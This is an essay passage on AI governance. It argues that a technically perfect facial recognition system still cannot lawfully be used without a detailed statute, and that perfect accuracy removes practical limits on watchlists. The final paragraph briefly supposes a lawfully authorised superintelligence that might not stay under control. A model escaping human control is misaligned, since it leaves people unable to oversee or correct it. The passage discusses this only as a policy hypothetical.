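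Using AI, like developing it, can cause irreversible harm. EDPB-EDPS describe the effect of biometric identification on people's expectation of anonymity in public as "irreversible". A city can remove its cameras, but residents who have learned to avoid protests may not return to them, and they cannot change their faces if somebody steals the database. This is a reason to set a stricter standard for turning the cameras on. The loss is still smaller than the one Hunt fears, because residents can vote, sue and campaign afterwards.

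### A perfect system without a law

Proof that a system is safe would not settle whether anybody should use it. Westover imagines a magic box that correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. He argues that blocking only the deployments it flagged as harmful would still be a mistake, because a thief might steal the company's algorithms and use them elsewhere. It also matters who gives the orders, since a perfectly aligned system could help a government track its opponents.

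Facial recognition is a clearer test. Suppose the city's police buy software that never makes a mistake. Of the 100,000 people who pass through the railway station each day, five are on the watchlist. The software finds all five, flags nobody else, and works equally well for every group. But no statute or published policy specifies when the police may scan faces or whom they may look for.

The condition on accuracy is met as clearly as any technical condition could be, yet the police may not switch the system on because they lack the detailed law that the test of legality requires. The legal condition is clearly unmet in all three senses, since any lawyer would agree on what is missing, anyone can search the statute book, and a court can declare the scanning unlawful. Test results would not be a defence, because the complaint is about the 99,995 people the police scanned without legal authority,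 none of whom the software misidentified.

Parliament could fix this by passing a detailed statute, without any change to the software. The police would then have to show that the scanning was necessary and proportionate. Perfect accuracy would help them in some ways, since the system would find the people it is meant to find and no innocent passenger would be searched because of a false match.

Perfect software would also make the intrusion worse, as INCLO and the 2021 open letter argue. It would remove a practical limit on the watchlist as well. With today's software, every added name brings more false alerts, which waste officers' time. With perfect software, the police could add every resident of the city with almost no extra mistakes, and only the law would stop them. Anyone who argues for better software therefore also has reason to support tighter rules on who may go on the list.

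In the opposite case, voters approve a superintelligence project in a referendum and parliament authorises it in a careful statute before anyone knows whether the system will stay under control. A court could uphold the statute and end every legal dispute about the project, but its ruling would not affect how the system behaved.
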